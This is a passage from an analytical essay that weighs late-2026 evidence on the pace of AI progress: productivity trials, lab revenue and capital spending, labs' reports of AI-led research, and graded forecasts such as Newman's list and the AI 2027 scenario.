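AI increased output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers on large, mature projects. He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while output per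 developer rose about 1.7 times.

### Revenue and capital spending

That bill is revenue for Anthropic, and it grew twentyfold while the customer's output did not double. Revenue shows that customers are willing to pay for AI, sometimes in the hope of benefits they have not yet seen.

Past capital spending is fairly well established because auditors check the annual accounts of listed companies. Plans are less certain because companies can cancel them. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77%, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. If they carry out these plans, spending will have kept growing geometrically, as Newman's list requires, though not all of the money goes on AI.

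AI companies usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that earns $5 billion in its best month has a run rate of $60 billion, even if it earned far less over the year. No auditor has checked the run rates below. OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion; OpenAI did not comment. OpenAI's revenue seems to have more than tripled in under a year, but the Axios figure is unconfirmed and may use a different definition of revenue. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single unnamed source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion.

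Growth in total revenue can also accelerate when no company's growth does. Suppose one company doubles its sales each year from $20 billion, while a newcomer multiplies its sales by ten each year from $1 billion. Their combined sales go from $21 billion to $50 billion and then to $180 billion. That is 2.4-fold growth in the first year and 3.6-fold in the next, because the newcomer makes up more of the total. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributes the apparent acceleration in AI revenue to Anthropic. He expects that Anthropic's growth might slow to that of the field now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

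Customers would pay for excellent coding tools even in the slow scenario, so high revenue alone is weak evidence of which scenario is right. Revenue from customers in many occupations would be better evidence, especially if they renewed their contracts after the trial period.

### Adoption, earnings and the wider economy

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cites Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, with the survey question unchanged. If adoption follows an S-curve at this pace, it will take more than three years to reach half of firms. But the figure counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has automated a department, so it would not rise if firms already using AI began to use it much more deeply.

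McKinsey's August 2026 survey includes a measure of how deeply companies use AI. The share of companies with over $1 billion in revenue that were scaling up their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. That is disappointing for anyone expecting rapid change, but the benefits could grow without changing the 37%, because a firm counts as a yes whether AI added 0.1% or 10% to its earnings. Competition can also hide benefits. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs and then its prices, customers gain and earnings stay flat.

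National productivity can also lag behind revenue because AI revenue is still small relative to the economy. The run rates reported for OpenAI and Anthropic total about $135 billion, from customers around the world, while the American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year. Even if all the customers were American and every dollar they spent brought two dollars' worth of extra output, the gain would be less than 1%, and statisticians would struggle to separate it from everything else that affects productivity. Firms also need time to change how they work. He and his colleagues compare their company's slow gains with those from computers between the 1970s and the 1990s, when computers raised productivity only in firms that also reorganised and trained their staff.

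An observer can look at places with few outside obstacles to find out whether slow adoption comes from regulation and inertia or from inflexible AI. If AI could already do most of the work in some unregulated trade, start-ups with a few staff and no old habits to protect should be taking customers from established firms. If they aren't, inertia is a poor explanation. If AI spreads quickly through unlicensed work but not through similar work that requires a licence, regulation is probably the cause.

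Management at the company that He and colleagues studied wanted AI used everywhere and set no limit on spending for it. The gains still came slowly and were small in old code. Reluctance to adopt AI can't explain much of that, so limits in the tools and in people's capacity to check the tools' output probably matter more.

### What laboratories report about their own research

Outsiders can now see part of the speed-up in AI research, the sign that Newman left off his list. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "collaborates" if it does large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" if it completes most of the task from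 a brief instruction while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It worked at the "collaborates" level or higher on more than 90%, but with full autonomy on none.

The rise is steep, but its meaning is less certain. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. AI-led work may also be work that nobody would otherwise have done. If staff do 100 tasks as before and Claude leads 35 extra ones, Claude leads 26% of the total without having replaced anyone. Some of Claude's work is additional in this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 software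 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

Even if all the AI-led work replaced human work, Amdahl's law would limit the effect. If the 26% is a share of working time and Claude reduces it to nothing, the whole becomes 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To reach the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated, the remaining 74% would also have to go 1.4 times as fast. That is plausible, since Claude collaborates on most of it, but the 26% alone doesn't imply a doubled pace. Anthropic has said that it sees no sustained doubling. METR's estimate doesn't contradict this, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below 2. The public can't settle the question from METR's report, because Anthropic withheld evidence that it thought could help other developers speed up.

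The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that much follows from the index. He argues that delegating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship only moderately faster, and he sees no clear improvement for users. He expects people to remain the bottleneck because they will still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He also warns that researchers who all use similar models may end up with similar ideas, so the field may not become more productive even if each researcher does.

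Anthropic answers this kind of objection by arguing that great insights are rare in AI research and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. But the company's own experience partly supports Narayanan. Human code review has become a bottleneck there, and staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Whether Claude learns to choose among those ideas matters more than how much code it writes. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. The size of this gain is doubtful, because another copy of Claude judged the sessions and the mix of tasks may have changed.

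OpenAI instead announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This can't be converted into a share of research that AI leads. Each laboratory chooses its own definition, tasks and judges, so a higher figure doesn't show that one company is ahead of another.

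Even a single company's figures can mislead if the tasks change. Naam reads OpenAI's chart of performance on its real research tasks as roughly flat while benchmark scores were rising. If he is right, the benchmarks exaggerate how much new models help researchers. But staff tend to give a better model harder work, so its success rate could stay level even though its ability had grown. OpenAI could check whether this explains the flat results by running every new model on a fixed set of past research tasks and having researchers grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

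## Combining the signs into a judgement

By late 2026 the public evidence about AI progress was mixed. Models had nearly exhausted the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but an AI-managed café had lost most of its money, and AI companies' revenue had grown far faster than any measured gain in their customers' output. Anyone who follows whichever result is newest will swing between the fast and slow scenarios, as many forecasters did in 2025 and 2026. A fixed procedure reduces the swings:

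1. Write down what each scenario predicts, with a date, a threshold and the source that will supply the figure. Include tasks that AI can't yet do, because people notice what AI does more easily than what it doesn't, as Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* points out.
2. Put signs that share a cause into one group.
3. Estimate how probable each group of results is in each scenario, and divide to get its likelihood ratio. Use a range where a single number would be a pretence.
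4. Multiply the starting odds by the ratios.
5. Record which future results would reverse the verdict.

People often skip the last step, which is to state what evidence would change their judgement. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known essay on AI progress, does state what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider slow forecasts if AI completes multiweek software projects autonomously or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both conditions need more precise wording. The agents that ported Bun did work that would probably have taken a person far longer than a few weeks, but an engineer supervised them. Without a stated limit on supervision, two observers could disagree about whether AI has already met the first condition.

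### Signs that share a cause

Suppose an observer thinks fast and slow progress equally likely, then sees record scores on two mathematics tests and a coding test. Taken alone, each record is twice as probable if progress is fast. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the records were independent, their ratios would multiply:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

The probability of fast progress would rise from 50% to 89%. But training on checkable problems tends to raise all three scores together. After the first record, the observer should expect the others in either scenario, so their ratios have to take the first into account. Suppose the second record then has a probability of 0.95 if progress is fast and 0.90 if it is slow, and the third has 0.98 and 0.96:

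2 × (0.95 / 0.90) × (0.98 / 0.96) ≈ 2.2

Now the observer learns that AI agents still fail almost all month-long office assignments. This result has a probability of 0.3 if progress is fast and 0.75 if it is slow, so its ratio is 0.4.

| | Scores treated as independent | Scores treated as sharing a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of fast progress after three scores | 8 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Odds after the office result | 3.2 to 1 | 0.86 to 1 |
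| Probability of fast progress | 76% | 46% |

The same four results favour fast progress in one calculation and slightly favour slow progress in the other. Real signs are rarely fully independent or fully dependent, so it is worth doing both calculations. If they favour different conclusions, the observer needs to find out more about the shared cause before adding more scores. A first good measurement of some neglected kind of work could be far more useful than another mathematics record.

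In Wiblin's review of the first half of 2026, for example, five developments brought his forecast for AGI forward: useful agents, rapid revenue growth, Anthropic's report that AI was speeding up its research, the jump in ability with Claude Mythos, and lower running costs than he had feared. The poor results on messy work pushed it back. Counting these as five signs against one overstates the evidence for fast progress, because the agents, the revenue and Anthropic's faster research all depend heavily on better coding.

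The finding on running costs is more independent. In January Wiblin had argued that more than half of the gains of 2025 might have come from letting models compute for longer on each question. If that continued, AI could cost more than the people it was meant to replace. Redwood Research later found in METR's data that successful AI work still cost about 3% as much as human work, even as the tasks grew longer. This is only one analysis of one benchmark, but it is directly relevant to Newman's requirement that AI be cost-effective. Overall, Wiblin brought his forecast forward by about a year, a smaller change than a count of five to one might suggest.

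### Newman's list in late 2026

Newman published his list on 6 January 2025. The grades below are judgements. Continuous learning has its own row because he thought AGI would probably need a breakthrough in it.

| What would count as fast | By the end of 2025 | By late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning gains are real, sustained and broad | Mixed reports on o3; no superhuman FrontierMath score | Nearly 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4; uneven gains elsewhere | Partly met |
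| Training methods extend to tasks without clear answers | Little public evidence | Better freelance work, but the cause is not public | Unreadable |
| AI does work that doesn't fit into a chat session | 2.5% of freelance projects acceptable | 21.3% acceptable; about 3% of month-long office assignments complete | Partly met |
| Fewer silly mistakes, and harder to trick | Small gains in consistency | Some models much steadier; resistance to attackers unclear | Partly met |
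| Agents in wide use in open settings | Coding agents took off in December; personal assistants did not | Common in software, uneven elsewhere | Partly met |
| Users hand over longer tasks and find it worthwhile | Programmers delegated whole projects | Agents ported half a million lines in 11 days | Met |
| Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts, and AI adapts as a new employee would | Little sign of such flexibility | About 22% of American firms use AI, mostly by fitting work to the tool | Partly met |
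| A larger model is better on many fronts at once | No clear case | Mythos brought six months of progress in three | Partly met |
| Data-centre spending grows geometrically | About $410 billion | About $725 billion planned | Met |
| One breakthrough a year on a par with reasoning models | None visible to the public | None visible to the public | Unmet |
| Continuous learning | Absent | No public solution | Unmet |

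Counting the grades would be misleading, because Newman asked for major progress on these signs, not completion. By that standard 2025 fell short, since the coding agents became useful only in its last weeks. There was major progress on most of the signs in 2026, but not on new techniques or continuous learning.

Newman's criterion was a fundamentally new technique each year, which an impressive model alone doesn't meet. Claude Opus 4.5 changed how programmers work, but apparently by scaling up existing methods. The criterion therefore appears unmet on public evidence, though a laboratory may have found a new technique it hasn't published.

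Continuous learning means picking up skills and knowledge while doing a job. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman distinguishes getting better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches from making progress on one tricky problem after days of effort. Today's models stop learning when their training ends. As he put it in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, they do everything in their first hour on the job. He also doubted that existing training methods could make up for this on long projects, because each practice attempt yields roughly one bit of information, success or failure, so a model practising on a month-long project would get only about one bit from a month of work.

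The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made continuous learning central to his forecast. He blames the slow uptake of AI in large companies on the difficulty of getting humanlike work out of the models, not on stodgy management (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Harnesses that keep notes and summaries, like the one GPT-6 Astra used on ARC-AGI-3, help within a single task but don't let a model learn from experience as an employee does. Still, coding agents became useful without continuous learning, so its absence is weaker evidence of slow progress than it seemed in mid-2025. Newman allowed that speed, breadth of knowledge and the ability to make a thousand attempts might compensate for one or two missing abilities.

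The slow scenario's record is mixed too. In it, commentators are still announcing the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030, and investment may temporarily pull back. It was right that o3 would be hit-and-miss, and it was more accurate than the fast scenario about breakthroughs. It also included larger models in 2025 or 2026 that would not match the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and perhaps not even the leap from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mythos fits this fairly well, so it does little to distinguish the scenarios. Newman meant the two scenarios as extremes, so an outcome between them was always likely.

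His later essays revisit parts of the list. In November 2025, after reporting on teams that used AI to build their own productivity tools, Newman wrote that his belief that full automation of software engineering was years away was "shaken, but not yet broken". As far as he knew, all those teams worked on small, new projects. By February 2026, in Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents*, he thought coding agents had gone through a phase change, probably triggered by Opus 4.5. He had not written code since early 2023, yet in one weekend he connected his own software to most of a long list of services including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp.

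But he didn't think agents were ready to deal with scammers, hackers or even sharp negotiators. He expected work on memory to take years, and thought it might be as large a project as developing language models had been. Much of his own AI-assisted coding had gone into getting better at AI-assisted coding, so he was also unsure whether a prominent sceptic was wrong to say that all this activity had little effect.

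### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

A more detailed scenario allows a more precise comparison. AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progress through the end of 2027. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during that final year. The group compares events with the scenario to estimate the relative pace of progress, then adjusts its forecasts. A pace of 0.5 means progress is half as fast as the scenario predicted.

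AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%, but the individual measures gave very different answers:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
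| 80% time horizon in coding | Two published versions | 104% or 66% of the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Higher than the group now estimates | Well behind |

Revenue was slightly ahead, but the coding benchmark had gained only 2.5 of the expected 13 points. The time horizon has two figures because the group's original graph contained an error. Progress was slower than the line on that graph but slightly faster than a typical run of the underlying model. The speed-up in research, or uplift, scored badly mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. Uplift was therefore behind the scenario from the start, and the low score is weak evidence of how fast it was growing.

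The overall figure also depends on how the group combines the measures. Seven of its 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power. The mean of all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median gives 84%. The group instead averaged within each category first, so that computing power would not count seven times, and got 58% to 66%.

A pace converts into dates by stretching the intervals. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication and the end was 33, so at 65%:

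21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or late 2027

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation assumes that events happen in the scenario's order and that the gaps between them all lengthen in the same proportion. Either assumption could be wrong.

By August 2026 the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how they were combined, and used 75% as its main figure. Progress may have quickened, but the group had also changed its list of predictions, dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the very slow SWE-bench result, and some predictions about computing power. Its largest quantitative miss was on public attention to AI. In the scenario, China also consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

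In the scenario, the leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have both already passed that figure, if the press reports are right. Some other predictions for that date will be hard to grade. A typical run of the model behind the scenario has AI succeeding 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about three working weeks, but METR's measurements were already unreliable for much shorter tasks.

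### Uplift and revenue as anchors

The AI Futures Project also has a mathematical model for forecasting the "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The model originally relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group has therefore added coding uplift and revenue as anchors, and gives uplift the most weight.

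Uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. A simplified version of the method needs only three estimates:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which from August 2026 leads to the spring of 2028. The result is sensitive to the present uplift:

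| Uplift now | Basis | Months remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's second trial | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | 13 |

Surveys and trials have not measured uplift well enough to choose between these rows. The growth rate is also uncertain. Uplift estimates in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthens this to 3.5 months because Mythos was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who think growth is slower. Growing enthusiasm among staff could also have inflated the trend.

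For the revenue anchor, the group relates the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is roughly a year's progress. The group extends this relation to guess how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company reserves for customers. The present growth rate also can't last. Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it had in early 2026, it would equal the whole world's GDP in early 2028. The group expects growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

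Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors led to much the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. The anchors also share assumptions about computing power and research. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent groups would be. Kokotajlo's co-authors trusted the model less. Eli Lifland added time for unknown flaws, as he had with an earlier model, which gave December 2028 when his own estimate was 2030. The model gave a 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030, which Brendan Halstead lowered to 60%.

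### Forecasters with the same evidence

Other forecasters use much the same public evidence but reach very different dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). It published the latest dates in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts.

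| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

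Some of the gap arises because the forecasts predict different events. An automated coder need only write software, while the Institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving this century, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Combined with that 80%, the dates imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts allow only for technical limits on AI progress, not for new laws or deliberate pauses. Even the wording of a question can move the median forecast by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

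Even people who define the event the same way can disagree about whether skill at checkable work will carry over to messy work and about how much automated research would speed up progress.

None of these forecasters has a record of predicting AGI, because no such forecast has yet come true or clearly failed. Their record on related questions is poor:

- In the survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. For the full automation of labour, it moved 48 years.
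- Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, the landmark forecast of the early 2020s, centred on the 2050s for AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* no longer finds that date plausible, although the report was right about the importance of scale.
- In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%. But the leading AI companies earned about twice as much as the forecasters had expected.
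- *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions for the year. One, with 80% confidence, was that AI would not play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Fable 5 finished one of the games in June in about 50 hours. At 80% confidence, one prediction in five should fail, so a single miss is no disgrace.

Forecasts have also followed the news. Scepticism in late 2025 pushed many people's AGI forecasts even later than before reasoning models appeared, according to 80,000 Hours. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) shows forecasts moving earlier again in 2026 and links this to Anthropic's rise. It adds that good Bayesians should not be able to predict which way their forecasts will next move. Someone who expects next year's news to favour fast progress should already have a shorter forecast.

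Extrapolations changed with the measurements. After GPT-5's launch, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that time horizons would double every 170 days and put 80% success on month-long tasks about four years away. If horizons double every four months, the same growth takes just under three years. The AI Futures Project (2026) gave its switch to METR's new task suite as one reason for Kokotajlo's move to mid-2028, so some of that move came from a change in how progress was measured.

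### Whether experts underestimate progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has argued that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The makers of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 both underestimated how quickly AI would catch up on their tests, which supports this view. When experts are repeatedly surprised in the same direction, they probably need to move their remaining forecasts that way too.

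The opposing case is that benchmarks are a biased sample of work. Designers want to compare current models, so they have little reason to publish a test on which every model will score zero for years. They also need answers that they can mark cheaply. Tasks on which AI makes no progress therefore rarely become benchmarks. An expert who underestimates benchmark scores may thus still be right about AGI. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* collects similar criticisms of METR's chart, including Witkin's view that it supports no meaningful conclusion.

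The record doesn't fully support either argument. Forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores in 2025, so they don't always underestimate benchmark results. They also underestimated revenue, which isn't a benchmark, so biased tests can't explain all the surprises. But much of that revenue came from coding, where AI is strongest, and early forecasts of useful personal assistants were too optimistic.

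More forecasts about messy work would help separate the two explanations. Experts could predict the Remote Labor Index score a year ahead, or the chance that an AI-managed shop will make a profit by a given date. These questions would resolve quickly and give forecasters the record that Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks. If experts underestimated those results too, their late dates for AGI would be much harder to defend.
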